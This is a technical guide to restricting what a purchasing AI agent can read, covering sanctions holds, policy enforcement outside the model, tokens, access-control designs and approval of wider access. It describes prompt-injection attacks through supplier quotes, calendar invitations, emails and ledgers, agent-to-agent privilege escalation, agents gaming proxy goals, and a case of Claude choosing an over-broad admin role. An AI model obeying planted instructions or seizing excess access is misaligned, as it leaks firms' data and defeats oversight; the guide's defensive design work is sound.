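The finance system should repeat the check before each payment, because a supplier that was clear in March may be on a sanctions list by May. In one of the two UK cases that WilmerHale discusses, a firm's first payment went through on the day the UK listed the recipient's owner, according to Mondaq. The firm committed another breach a month later, which was a significant reason OFSI included the first payment in the penalty. WilmerHale infers that OFSI may tolerate an isolated failure on the day of a listing if the firm's controls otherwise work.

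A simpler design would give the agent a screening tool and tell it to use it before every order. But the agent may skip the check during a long task, or check a parent company and then order from a subsidiary with a similar name. A supplier could also write in its quote that compliance has already approved it. Suppose the firm places 5,000 orders a year, spread evenly across its suppliers, and the agent runs the check 99 times in 100. About 100 orders would go to the 20 suppliers with sanctions holds, and about one of those would go through unchecked each year. If that supplier turned out to be sanctioned, the firm could be penalized for that single order under strict liability.

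OFAC's 2019 guidance on compliance programmes doesn't discuss agents, but it supports making the sanctions check a required step in the order process. OFAC expects a firm's controls to identify prohibited transactions, stop them and escalate them to the right staff. An optional screening tool can identify a problem, but it can't reliably stop the order because the agent may not call it. OFAC also expects firms to test their screening software routinely. Morrison Foerster's 2021 advice includes checks that prevent staff from overruling controls, so the buyer who approves an order should not be able to release a sanctions hold.

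An agent could still commit the firm outside the order system. If it emails a supplier to accept an offer, it may create a contract that was never screened. The firm can reduce this risk by agreeing with its suppliers that only a numbered order from the system is binding, and by giving the agent no other way to pay.

### What a "hold" reveals

Even a one-word answer gives the agent some information. Suppose the service covered only sanctions and the agent could ask about any supplier. With 1,000 queries, it could list all 20 suppliers with sanctions holds, including those whose match is still under review, without reading any screening records.

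Answering only about orders that a buyer has approved prevents this kind of search. The agent then learns about one supplier at a time, and a person has to approve an order for each answer. Using the same message for all 100 held suppliers also hides the reason. Since 20 of the 100 holds concern sanctions, the probability that a particular hold does is

20/100 = 20 per cent.

An agent that took every hold to mean a sanctions match would be wrong four times out of five. A hold is still informative, because it raises the probability of a match from 2 per cent (20 of 1,000 suppliers) to 20 per cent. A "clear" lowers it to zero, at least for matches the firm has already found.

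Both restrictions are necessary. With unlimited queries, an agent could list all 100 held suppliers and know that every sanctions case was among them. If each department had its own message, the agent could learn the reason for a hold from a single pending order.

Hiding the sanctions cases behind a shared message also requires enough other holds. If the firm had five other holds instead of 80, the probability that a given hold concerned sanctions would be 20/25, or 80 per cent. The agent can also draw inferences from how long a hold lasts. Suppose 30 of the 80 other holds concern expired insurance and end within a week, while every sanctions hold lasts longer. The probability that a hold still in place after a week concerns sanctions is then 20/70, or about 29 per cent. To avoid this, the order system can close a stopped order permanently and not tell the agent when the hold ends. Other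 data the agent may read can raise the probability further, as a later section discusses.

Because these holds share one message, the buyer can't tell an expired insurance certificate from a sanctions match, though the first might take an afternoon to fix and the second several weeks. The department responsible for the hold can contact the supplier about the certificate, and a buyer who needs to know the reason can request it through the process for wider access described later.

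### What to tell the supplier

A supplier that expected an order may ask why it didn't get one. The agent can't disclose a reason it never received, but it might invent one, such as telling the lowest bidder that its price was too high. It is safer for the agent to send a fixed message that the firm is not proceeding with the order, and to pass any questions to a person.

Compliance usually has more freedom to explain than the phrase "tipping off" suggests. In the UK, the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 makes it an offence for people in regulated businesses, such as banks and many law firms, to reveal that someone has reported suspected money laundering if this is likely to harm an investigation. In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act bars a financial institution from telling the subject of a suspicious activity report that it has filed one. A valve manufacturer normally falls outside both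 rules, and a possible match with a public sanctions list is not in itself a report of either kind. However, the UK act also makes it an offence to prejudice certain investigations, and this can apply to anyone who knows or suspects that one is under way. If the police have contacted the firm about a supplier, compliance should take legal advice before saying anything.

Where no such restriction applies, talking to the supplier can help both sides. OFAC suggests that a person mistaken for someone on a sanctions list send the organisation a copy of their identity document and a screenshot from OFAC's public search tool to show that the details differ. The person can do this only if they know about the match. When deciding on a penalty, OFSI may count it in a firm's favour that the firm contacted a company directly about who controls it. The manufacturer may still prefer not to alert a supplier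 under inquiry, but in most cases that is its own choice.

### The case for showing buyers the sanctions status

US federal procurement does nearly the opposite. The U.S. Code's *Title 41* requires the government to keep a database on the integrity and performance of contractors, including whether they appear on any of five OFAC lists. It covers holders of federal contracts or grants above $500,000 if there is information to record about them. Before awarding a contract above a set value, the responsible official must review the database and consider everything in it about the bidder, and the contract file must show how the official did so.

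The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of federal agencies, offers them eight commercial tools for examining suppliers' finances, affiliates and supply chains through its *Supply Chain Risk Illumination Professional Tools and Services (SCRIPTS) Blanket Purchase Agreement* (2025). GSA compares the results to a credit report and encourages agencies to share what they learn.

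The reason for this design is that judging a supplier is part of buying from it. An official with both the bid and the supplier's history can notice that a price makes no sense for the claimed origin of the goods. She can also avoid spending weeks on an offer from a bidder the government can't use.

But the federal database mainly contains public or settled facts, such as a listing, a conviction or a contract that ended in default. The law does not require officials to record unresolved matches in it. The government must also notify contractors when it adds information about them, and they may comment. The statute is therefore a good reason to show buyers a confirmed listing, but a much weaker reason to show them a suspicion.

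Both designs should catch listed suppliers equally well if they keep the automatic stop in the order path. A buyer who sees the risk data is more likely to notice a disguised owner or a false origin, though a firm that hides the data can recover much of this advantage by sending its price data to compliance. The greater danger is that a firm relies on the buyer's judgement instead of the stop. Adani's staff knew of the allegations about their supplier but seem to have believed that competitors were behind them.

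Showing the status saves time. If holds fall evenly across suppliers, about one order in ten stops at the last step when the manufacturer hides the status. The buyer can usually turn to the next bid, because all three suppliers on a shortlist will be on hold only about once in 1,000 tenders. But the next bid will often cost more, and its price may have expired by then.

Hiding the status protects confidentiality better, especially when the buyer is an agent, because an agent is more likely than a human to tell the supplier about an unresolved match.

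The manufacturer can adopt the part of the federal approach that reveals nothing confidential. If five of its 20 sanctions cases are on a public list, it can remove those companies from the supplier file so that the agent no longer wastes time on their bids. Sanctions would then account for 15 of the remaining 95 holds, so the probability that a hold is due to sanctions would also fall, from 20 to about 16 per cent.

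## Enforcing the limit outside the model

The manufacturer has a table of the data its purchasing agent may read. To enforce it, a component called the enforcement point has to compare each tool call with the table and refuse calls that fall outside it. The enforcement point has to be separate from the model, because a supplier's text can influence what the model does.

### Why an instruction in the prompt is not a limit

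Writing "do not read risk scores" in the agent's instructions is the easiest way to limit its access. This makes a query less likely, but the agent can still read the scores. Surapani and colleagues add that nobody can verify the model's behaviour against every text an attacker might write, and that an auditor has no recorded decision to check. They also point out that developers train agents on measurable stand-ins for their goals, and that agents sometimes score well in ways that defeat those goals. An agent trained to pick suppliers that deliver on time might start querying the risk scores because they improve its picks.

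In *The Agent Access Model*, a design that the internet company Cloudflare published in August 2026, Silverlock writes, "A boundary you can talk your way past is not a boundary." The agent's instructions are more useful for listing the data it can access, so that the enforcement point has to refuse fewer calls, than for enforcing the limit.

### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose a buyer on the valve team asks the agent to compare the three bids in tender 118.

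Before that, an administrator has to register the agent under its own identity. In guidance from July 2026, Microsoft recommends a dedicated identity with a named human owner and a written purpose, and warns against sharing one credential among several agents. If three agents share an account, nobody can tell from the log which of them ran a query, and closing the account stops all three. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies add that each agent should have its own cryptographic keys, and that systems should refuse any agent missing from a central register.

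When the buyer starts the task, an identity service issues a token, a digital credential which records that this agent is acting for this buyer on tender 118. The token expires after 15 minutes, and the service signs it so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. The host, the program around the model, attaches the token to each call. The model never sees it, so an injected instruction can't make the model print it.

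Silverlock also uses the DPoP standard to tie the token to a secret key that the host holds, so a thief who copies the token can't use it elsewhere. DPoP protects the address and type of each request but not its contents, so the host has to make sure it sends exactly the query that the enforcement point approved.

Amazon Web Services' *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (August 2026) describes a sample agent that serves a sales department and a finance department. When an employee logs in, the login service writes the employee's department into a signed token. Amazon's software checks the signature, expiry time and department before any of the agent's code runs. The agent then exchanges the token for database credentials that last 15 minutes and are tagged with the department. The agent's own account has no access to the database, so a hijacked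 agent can't use it to get wider access.

In the manufacturer's case, the model now writes a request for the quotes, and the host sends it to the enforcement point with the token. The enforcement point looks up the policy for this kind of task:

```
POLICY  compare-bids

Who        the purchasing agent, acting for a buyer
When       the tender is open and the buyer is responsible for it
May read   quotes: supplier number, part, quantity, price,
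             specification, delivery date, payment terms
             (this tender only)
           price lists: current prices for the same parts
           orders: the same parts, last 24 months
           delivery summary: share late, average delay
           finance: the firm's current cost of money
May write  draft orders for this tender
Otherwise  refuse, and record the attempt
```

The agent's first query falls within the policy:

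```
SELECT supplier_no, price, delivery_date, payment_days
FROM quotes WHERE part = 'V-40'
```

The query doesn't mention a tender. Suppose the database holds 14 quotes for this valve from five tenders. The database takes the tender number from the token, adds a condition that limits the query to tender 118, and returns three rows. This is a row limit. A column limit restricts the same query to the seven quote fields in the policy.

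The next query does not fall within it:

```
SELECT supplier_no, risk_score
FROM suppliers WHERE supplier_no IN (212, 407, 655)
```

The policy doesn't include the supplier table, so the enforcement point refuses the call, whatever led the agent to make it. Surapani and colleagues describe a similar case in which a calendar assistant reads an invitation with a hidden request to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The enforcement point refuses the salary lookup because the personnel system is outside the task, and refuses the email because the task doesn't include sending one, so no software has to recognise the invitation as an attack.

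The database also needs its own limits, because a query can use a column without returning it. If the firm only deleted risk scores from the query results, the agent could ask for the prices of all bidders with a risk score above 70 and learn which bidders those were. Column permissions in a typical SQL database prevent this, because they cover every column a query mentions.

A database can refuse a query that is too broad, or it can narrow the query. AWS's August design refuses any request for another department's rows. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes another AWS example, an agent for claims data, in which the database runs the broad query but returns only the rows and columns the caller may see. Narrowing interrupts the agent less often but can mislead it. If the agent asks for the average price across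 all quotes for the valve, it gets the average of three quotes and may report it as the average of all 14. The answer should state that it covers only tender 118.

After the database responds, another filter removes whatever the task doesn't need. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Building agentic AI applications with a modern data mesh strategy on AWS* describes a gateway that checks the token on incoming requests and redacts data from the responses. The manufacturer could use such a filter on quote records to delete colleagues' free-text comments, such as "wants prepayment, bank has cut its credit". The filter is most useful with outside services that return whole records. It is a poor main defence because the data have already left the database, so an error in the filter exposes them.

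Finally, the enforcement point writes a log entry. For the refused query, it records the time, the agent, the buyer, the tender, the columns requested, the rule that applied and the outcome. Microsoft recommends adding an identifier that links the records of one task across systems. Silverlock wants entries to show whether a call read or changed data, and how much data it touched. Silverlock does not accept the model's own account as evidence, because an attacker who can steer the model can also steer its account. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise giving agents no write access to logs. Surapani and colleagues point out that even in a complete log, a signed entry proves whose credential authorised the task, but not that the person intended a particular call.

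### Where to check, and how often

Surapani and colleagues compare six places for an enforcement point, from a guard beside the model to a check inside the service that owns the data. An enforcement point closer to the data is harder to bypass but has less information about the task. In the calendar case, software that follows the whole task can detect that an invitation prompted the email. The email service receives only a valid credential and an outside address, so it has to block all outside mail or let this message through. But the service can stop a call that another program makes without going through the guard.

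The manufacturer can enforce the ban on risk scores in the database, because none of this agent's tasks requires them. The limit to one tender depends on the task, so the database can apply it only if the token carries the tender number. Many cloud systems lack such information about the task. Surapani and colleagues found that Amazon's Bedrock Agents platform checks every call against the agent's permissions but doesn't record which person or task the call serves. AWS's August design adds the person's department but not the task, though AWS says the same mechanism can carry other facts, such as a project assignment.

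An agent that can run code could try to bypass the gateway and connect directly to the database. Silverlock therefore adds a second check in the network, which lets the agent's traffic reach only approved destinations. A failure in one check should not disable the other, but if the policy service they share stops working, both should block everything. The agent then stops working during an outage, which seems acceptable for a purchasing department but may not be for a hospital.

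A single check at start-up misses any later change in the facts behind the decision, though it is simpler and keeps the agent running when the policy service is down. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical customer-support agent that receives broad access at start-up and reuses the stored permission. An attacker who takes over one of its components can use account-management functions that should have required a new check, and then reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. According to AWS, every step an agent takes needs its own decision, whereas older document-search systems had one checkpoint.

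Checking every call helps only if the check uses current information. Suppose the buyer hands tender 118 to a colleague at noon. A token issued at 11:55 is valid until 12:10, so an enforcement point that only reads the token would allow queries for another ten minutes. An enforcement point that looks up who is responsible for the tender would refuse them from noon. Surapani and colleagues identify this as a general weakness of tokens, which expire at a set time rather than when the task ends.

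### Whose rights the agent uses

The agent can act with its own rights, with the user's rights, or with only the rights they share. Suppose the agent may read the quotes in every tender, a junior buyer may read only those in her own tenders, and the head of purchasing may also read risk scores.

| Request | Agent's rights | User's rights | Only what both hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The junior buyer asks about her own tender | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
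| The junior buyer asks about a colleague's tender | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| The agent queries risk scores for the head of purchasing | Refused | Allowed | Refused |

An agent that uses only its own rights becomes a confused deputy, because the junior buyer can use it to read tenders that are closed to her. If it uses only the user's rights, the limit on risk scores no longer applies when a senior person starts the task. AWS argues for using the user's rights because an agent serving two departments then needs no access rules in its own code. That suits an assistant that only fetches what its user could fetch anyway. The purchasing agent is supposed to see less than its user, so the manufacturer needs to limit it to what both sets of rights allow. Silverlock computes this overlap when a task starts. It finds what the task's template, the user and the agent all permit, and then applies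 the data owner's rules.

The overlap also has drawbacks. If a buyer has no access to the warehouse's delivery records, the agent can't read them for her either, so the firm has to give both access to the summary. A nightly job that updates price lists has no user, so it must run on the agent's own rights, which the firm should keep very narrow. Microsoft finds that teams often fail to document which arrangement they use. After an incident, they can't tell who authorised an action or which approvals it required.

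Two extensions of OAuth, the standard for delegated access that PAuth tries to improve on, help put this into practice. Token exchange (RFC 8693) lets a program trade one token for another that is valid for a different service and can carry fewer rights. The new token can name the user, the agent acting for her, and any agents earlier in the chain. AWS uses it to reach Salesforce, an outside sales system, which then applies its own rules for that user. Without token exchange, the agent would have to log in under a broad account of its own and filter the results itself, or send the user to a consent page in a browser, which doesn't work for background tasks. The standard doesn't require the new token to carry fewer rights, so the firm has to configure this.

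Rich authorization requests (RFC 9396) replace a short permission such as "read quotes" with a structured description. The manufacturer's description could allow the agent to read the seven fields in the quotes table for tender 118. Surapani and colleagues note that services have no shared vocabulary for such descriptions and that no standard defines how to translate a user's sentence into one. Without a shared vocabulary, a supplier's system couldn't interpret "tender". A single firm can manage both problems internally by defining its own terms and writing a template for each type of task.

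The Model Context Protocol, the common standard for connecting agents to tools, adopted some of these ideas in its July 2026 revision. Each token must now name the server it is for, and a server can request further permission when an operation requires it. The rules cover only the connection between the host and the first server. If that server passes a request on to another agent, the protocol doesn't ensure that that agent has narrower rights.

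### Roles, attributes and relationships

The policy must also specify who qualifies for access. A role grants a fixed set of permissions to everyone with the same job. Roles are easy to administer, but a "buyer" role covers every tender in the firm. Microsoft recommends smaller roles built around tasks, such as "create a draft ticket". It describes how access grows when a team gives its agent a broad "Reader" role because that is quick, later needs the agent to fix what it finds, and adds more write access than the fix requires.

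Attribute-based access control grants or refuses a request based on facts about the user, the data and the circumstances, such as whether a tender is open. It allows finer rules, but its decisions can be wrong if the facts are wrong. Surapani and colleagues warn against relying on attributes that the model supplies. If the agent fills in the purpose of its own request, it can label any query "bid comparison". The tender's status should come from the purchasing system and the buyer's department from the personnel system.

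Relationship-based access depends on how a person is connected to a record, for example as the buyer responsible for a tender. It handles staff changes well, because reassigning the tender moves the access with it. But it can't express whether a series of steps still serves the original task.

The manufacturer's policy combines roles, attributes and relationships. The buyer role gives access to the quotes table, the tender's status is an attribute, and responsibility for the tender is a relationship. Surapani and colleagues also conclude that agents need a mixture. Silverlock adds that if a firm writes one template per type of task, the number of policies does not grow with the number of agent runs.

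### Mandatory access control for agents

In many systems, the owner of a file can share it with anyone. Under mandatory access control, central rules override the wishes of owners, users and programs. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, apply this idea to agents with a system named SEAgent, which works as follows:

1. Developers label each tool. The labels cover what the tool acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive it is, and whether its output is private or untrustworthy. Agents and document stores also get labels.
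2. During a task, the software keeps a graph of which tools, agents and stores have passed information to which others.
3. Before each tool call, it searches the graph for a path that matches a rule. One rule blocks email if the agent has already read highly sensitive personal data.
4. The matching rule allows the call, blocks it or refers it to the user. If no rule matches, the call goes ahead.

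Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on two public benchmarks that plant malicious instructions in the material an agent reads. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39 per cent of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. On InjecAgent, no attack succeeded against SEAgent, even when the researchers put the instructions in a document store. Those document-store attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent between 50 and 80 per cent of the time.

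On API-Bank, a set of 214 tasks used to measure the effect on ordinary work, SEAgent raised no false alarms on tasks with one or two tools and two on tasks with three or more, a rate of about 5 per cent. In a version of the test that used its memory component, the average share of correct tool calls fell from 73 to 68 per cent, but on two-tool tasks it fell from 74 to 50 per cent. In a separate test, checking the rules added less than 0.006 seconds per task on average, so speed is a weak reason to check them only at start-up.

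If the labels are right and a rule covers the path, SEAgent always blocks the call, whatever the text contains. But calls that match no rule go through, whereas the manufacturer's policy would block them. A user can also choose "always allow this pattern", which adds a permanent exception, so the control is not fully mandatory. The evidence on agents that trick other agents comes from case studies, because no large benchmark for this exists. Ji and colleagues also assume that agents exceed their rights only when an attacker prompts them to, so the results don't show how often an agent would read restricted data on its own initiative.

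The labels would be hard to set for a purchasing agent. One of SEAgent's rules blocks any moderately or highly sensitive write after the agent has read untrusted outside material. Reading quotes and then drafting an order follows that sequence, so the rule would block nearly every purchase. Both false alarms in the tests occurred when the agent read Wikipedia and then tried to save a health record or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, but anyone can edit it. The manufacturer would do better to label the program that extracts fixed fields from quotes as trusted and leave the original documents untrusted.

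Silverlock's design also makes the agent's rights depend on what it has already read. When a tool returns protected data, the host withholds the data and removes some of the agent's abilities, such as contacting outside addresses. It releases the data only after every enforcement point has confirmed the change, and the agent regains those abilities only in a newly authorised task. In Silverlock's example, an agent reconciles a payment processor's report with two ledgers. One ledger contains a hidden instruction to attach the account history to a support request. The task originally allowed support requests, but the agent lost that ability before it received the report, so the attempt fails.

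The manufacturer could use this to protect rival bids, which the agent has to read and could leak. Once the agent has opened the quotes for tender 118, it can no longer send free-text email. Emails to a supplier then come from a new task that can access only that supplier's quote. This task can't answer a supplier who asks "how far are we from the lowest price?", though a buyer may prefer that. Information-flow control, covered in a later section, tracks sensitivity more finely, through every step and result.

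### Training the model to check permissions

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Authorization*, instead put the check inside the model by training it to reason about permissions before it answers. The system prompt lists the user's permissions, and labels mark what each document or tool requires. The model writes down which permission the request needs, then which permissions the user has, then whether they match, before it answers or refuses. The training data included users with the right permission, users with a wrong one and members of the public with none.

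Li and colleagues tested this on three small models, of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and five datasets. Two datasets covered knowledge the models had learned in training, two covered questions about supplied documents, and one covered phone commands. The trained models refused nearly 100 per cent of unauthorised requests. Their accuracy on authorised phone commands was within a point of that of models with ordinary fine-tuning, but on a broad test of academic knowledge it was three to ten points lower.

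The researchers then used persuasive and disguised prompts to try to extract restricted knowledge. These prompts never succeeded more than 0.27 per cent of the time against the two larger models. The smallest model resisted users with the wrong permission equally well, but it answered 6.5 per cent of the questions from members of the public without any attack, and up to 9.1 per cent under attack.

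Even the low error rates matter for an agent that makes many calls. If the purchasing agent made 5,000 requests for restricted data in a year and the model wrongly granted 0.14 per cent of them, about seven would succeed. When documents are supplied in the prompt, the firm has already sent the restricted text, such as its investigation notes, to the model and is relying on the model not to repeat it. The firm would also have to repeat the training whenever it changed models, which may not be possible with a commercial model.

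But training the model to refuse might reduce how often the agent uses information that no enforcement point can withhold, such as names from the public sanctions lists that were in its training data. For the firm's own records, this training can at most add a check before the database's limits apply.

### How restricted data get in despite correct database rules

A database rule controls reads from that database. Copies of the same facts elsewhere need rules of their own.

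Agents often find documents through a search index, a copy of the text arranged for lookup by meaning. The program that builds the index has to read everything in it, so it usually has wider rights than any single user. In AWS's August design, each document in the index carries a department tag, and the agent's code adds a department filter to every search. AWS says this is weaker than its database control because the filter is part of the application and Amazon's permission system cannot require it. A search without the filter could return documents from every department. For stricter isolation, AWS recommends a separate store for each department, with permissions on the store itself. An AWS article on document search also calls such filters a baseline, because they do not take permissions from the original source. If the compliance department restricts a file after indexing, a search may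 still return it.

Separate stores cost more to maintain, and a document that concerns two departments must go into both. The manufacturer can choose between separate stores and a shared, filtered one based on how much harm a missing filter would do. Quotes from different tenders can share a store with a filter, since a mistake would expose only an old price. Investigation notes belong in a store the purchasing agent cannot access.

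Email attachments can get around a limit on which database columns the agent can read. Suppose the agent is allowed to read a supplier's quote but not its credit report, and someone attaches the credit report to the email containing the quote. If the agent's tool opens the whole message, the agent can see the report even though it is blocked from the risk table. The program that extracts data from emails should pass on only the permitted fields and drop attachments and any links to them.

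An agent's memory can carry facts from one task to another. If the head of purchasing mentions that a supplier is under investigation, the agent may save the remark and retrieve it for a junior buyer a week later. SEAgent keeps a separate memory for each user, tags each entry with its origin, and restores the entry's path in the graph when the agent uses it again. Silverlock's design examines restored memory before enabling any tools, and starts the task with restrictions if it can't classify the contents.

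Caches, which store answers so that software needn't compute them twice, cause a similar leak. Silverlock regards it as an authorisation bug when software computes an answer with one person's rights and reuses it for another. The cache should therefore reuse an answer only for the same user and task, although it then saves less computation.

Logs also accumulate restricted data if they record full prompts and answers. An agent that can read the logs for troubleshooting could then see data it isn't allowed to get from the database. Silverlock argues that useful logs don't need to capture all of this text. But Microsoft warns against recording only the model's final answer, because investigators then can't see the calls and permissions behind it.

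An error message such as "access denied: supplier 407, column fraud_inquiry" reveals that the column exists, and perhaps that the supplier has an entry in it. As with holds, the agent should receive the same short message for every refusal, such as "not available for this task". Staff who need the details can find them in the log.

Restricted data is harder to block when it comes through other agents. Suppose the risk team has an assistant that is allowed to read risk scores, and the purchasing agent asks it whether supplier 407 is safe. The assistant queries the scores with its own valid rights and answers. The purchasing agent learns whether the supplier is safe even though every database rule has worked. Ji and colleagues demonstrated this kind of attack with a web-search agent that had no access to a door lock but could ask the smart-lock agent to open the door. Hidden instructions in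 retrieved web content could trigger the same request.

To prevent this, the assistant has to act with the purchasing agent's rights when it works on the purchasing agent's request. Token exchange makes this possible, because the new token can record who made the request. But that record doesn't restrict the assistant's access by itself, so the identity service must also issue the assistant a token without access to risk scores. A simpler measure is to block messages between the two agents, since the purchasing agent has no task that requires the assistant.

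An agent that is allowed to read restricted data can also reveal it to people who aren't. Kolhe (2026), in *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience*, gives an example from the OpenID Foundation, a standards body. A finance chief adds an agent with her own access rights to a group chat, a junior analyst asks it about the pay budget, and everyone in the chat learns what the chief executive earns. Kolhe also lists four serious flaws in commercial products from 2025, three of which followed the same pattern. In one, an attacker emailed hidden instructions to a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. The user never opened the email, but Copilot read it along with the user's own files and encoded the files' contents in a web address that led to the attacker. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw. The fourth flaw let an attacker who knew only a person's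 email address impersonate that person.

Kolhe, of the identity company Okta, proposes that the agent retrieve only what every recipient is allowed to see. This works if the recipients have similar rights, but in a chat that includes a warehouse clerk, the purchasing agent could show hardly any of the bids. Silverlock considers the general problem unsolved and cites CI-Work, a benchmark of simulated office tasks in which agents violated privacy rules in 16 to 51 per cent of cases. The manufacturer can avoid most of this problem by having the agent report only to the buyer who started the task, who then decides what to forward.

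## Authorising wider access

The enforcement point refuses every call outside the purchasing agent's policy, and a few of those calls will be necessary for a purchase. The firm therefore needs a way to widen the agent's scope for one task without changing the policy for every task. A grant is a recorded decision to do this, with a stated purpose and an end date.

### From a refused call to an expired grant

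In tender 118, the agent drafts an order for supplier 407, and the order system replies that the supplier is on hold. The agent tries to look up the reason.

1. The enforcement point refuses the call. The agent receives the usual short message, "not available for this task", and may file a request.
2. The host fills in a form that states which field the agent wants, about which supplier, for what purpose and for how long.
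3. The host sends the form to the data owner.
4. The owner refuses, approves, or approves something narrower.
5. If the owner approves, the identity service issues a new token that covers only the approved field and supplier. The agent's ordinary token stays as it was.
6. The agent reads the field, and the enforcement point logs the read under the number of the grant.
7. The new token expires at the stated time, or when the task ends if that comes first.
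8. The host clears what the agent retained, including saved memories and cached answers.

The form for this request might look like this:

```
REQUEST 2031

From the firm's records
  Agent and buyer   purchasing agent, for the buyer on tender 118
  Field             reason for hold
  Supplier          407 only
  Decision          whether to wait for this supplier
  Duration          one hour
From the agent (unchecked)
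  "No other bidder can deliver by Friday."
```

The host fills in the upper part from the purchasing system or a fixed list of choices, because the model could otherwise describe any request as urgent and harmless. The agent's own sentence may be true, but it may also have come from a supplier's email.

The third step fails if nobody knows who the owner is. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports on a survey in which the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, questioned 228 IT and security professionals. Responsibility for agents' access was split among security, development, engineering and IT teams, and some organisations could not name an owner.

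Clearing the model's context is necessary because an expired token only prevents new reads. Otherwise, the reason for the hold remains in the text the model uses to write its next message. The host can mostly avoid this by using the grant in a separate short session that returns only the result the task needs and then ends.

### Who may approve

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies want firms to prohibit agents from changing their own privileges. They also want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions require a person's approval. If an agent could approve its own requests, there would be no effective limit on its access, because any text that persuaded it to request more data would also persuade it to approve the request.

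An agent may ask for more access than its task needs even when no attacker is involved. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case at the company in which an employee asked Claude, its AI model, to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. A separate program that reviews the agent's actions detected the mismatch and blocked Claude from proceeding.

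The buyer shouldn't approve either, because she wants the order to go through and doesn't own the data. She can confirm that the tender is real and the deadline is Friday, but compliance should decide whether the agent needs to know about a sanctions match. Similarly, Michael Scott, security chief of the data-access company Immuta, says in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* that he can assess risks and put controls in place, but that the data owners often know better whether a data set suits a particular task.

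One approver is enough for most requests. A second is worthwhile when the data have two owners, for example when the reason for a hold quotes a credit score that belongs to the risk team. The firm should also require two people to release a sanctions hold, since a mistake can lead to a penalty. If an approver has a stake in the purchase, someone who has none should take their place.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest that several agents could jointly approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person should join them when the stakes are high. A second agent seems a weak safeguard for restricted data, because the same planted text could mislead both agents.

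### The only supplier that can deliver in time

Suppose the plant needs the valves by Friday, and of the three bidders only supplier 407 can deliver by then. At this manufacturer, compliance replies to all requests about holds, even when another department placed the hold. Otherwise the sender of the reply would reveal what kind of hold it was. Compliance could give four answers:

| Answer | What the agent learns | What happens to the order |
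|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Nothing new | It stays blocked, and nobody is working on it |
| Release or confirm the hold | Whether the firm may buy from 407 | It goes ahead, or the firm rules the supplier out |
| Disclose the reason to the agent for an hour | The reason | It stays blocked |
| Hand the case to a human buyer | That a person has taken over | The buyer looks for another solution |

Compliance has to treat similar requests alike to keep its refusals from revealing anything. Of the 100 holds, 20 concern sanctions. If compliance gave the agent the reason for the other 80 and refused only for these 20, every refusal would identify a sanctions case. Compliance should therefore decide from the form whether the agent may have the reason, before opening the supplier's record.

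To release or confirm the hold, the responsible department checks whether the reason still applies. If the hold was for an insurance certificate that arrived yesterday, the order can go out today. This answer also reveals a little. If departments can lift 40 of the 80 other holds at short notice but none of the sanctions holds, the probability that a confirmed hold concerns sanctions is

20/(20 + 40) ≈ 33 per cent.

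Disclosing one field about one supplier for one hour reveals the most, even though it looks like the most careful grant. The agent might read that a director of supplier 407 may be on a sanctions list and mention it in its next email to the supplier. The time limit hardly helps, because reading the field takes less than a second. The order also remains blocked, because the agent can't lift the hold or find out the director's date of birth.

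Unlike the agent, a human buyer can ask the plant to run the old valves for another week, pay a different bidder for air freight, or accept a similar part. She may not need to know the reason for the hold to do this. An estimate that it will last "at least three weeks" could be enough. If it isn't, compliance can explain the reason by phone and tell her what she may repeat, but she still can't release the hold herself.

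Compliance need only release or confirm the hold, because the agent's next step depends solely on whether the firm may buy. If compliance confirms the hold, or can't decide before Friday, it should hand the case to the buyer. It should do this for every kind of hold, or a handover would suggest that the hold concerned sanctions.

### What the current standards provide

OAuth lets a program ask for more permissions partway through its work. This is called step-up authorization, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) also uses it. MCP's fifth and latest version came out on 28 July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

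Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes how a host application can request wider access. The host should start with a minimal set of permissions and add others as it needs them, an approach known as incremental consent. If its token doesn't cover an operation, the tool's server returns an "insufficient scope" error listing the permissions required. The host adds these to the permissions it already has and requests a new token, usually by sending the user to a consent page in a browser. It then retries the call, no more than a few times. Servers should list every missing permission at once, so that the user doesn't have to approve a single operation in several rounds. But the protocol makes authorisation optional, so a firm can't assume that a tool it buys supports any of this.

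The manufacturer would have to adapt the exchange in several places. The error names the missing permission, so the host should keep that detail from the model. The new token carries the old permissions as well as the new ones, so an agent's access grows over a long session unless the identity service issues the extra permission separately. The consent page normally goes to the user, here the buyer, so the identity service has to send the request to compliance instead.

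A consent page also requires someone at a browser, and no one is there when an agent works overnight. *Intent, Not Just Permissions*, a post by Auth0, which sells login services, recommends an OpenID standard called CIBA for such cases. The agent's software sends an approval request to a person's phone and waits for the answer. The phone is also safer than the agent's own chat window, because a hijacked agent can't change what the phone displays or approve the request itself.

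None of this shows whether the approver is present. If a compliance officer logs in at nine and leaves her desk, her token may still work at five. *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol*, a standard by Bertocci and Campbell (2023), lets a server reject a token because the login behind it is too old or too weak, and specify what kind of fresh login it would accept. WorkOS's *MCP* (2026), another post by a seller of login software, points out that MCP has not adopted this standard, and that many developers confuse it with MCP's similarly named process for requesting wider permissions. As a result, a program that should ask for a fresh login can instead ask for wider permissions, and gain access when nobody may be watching.

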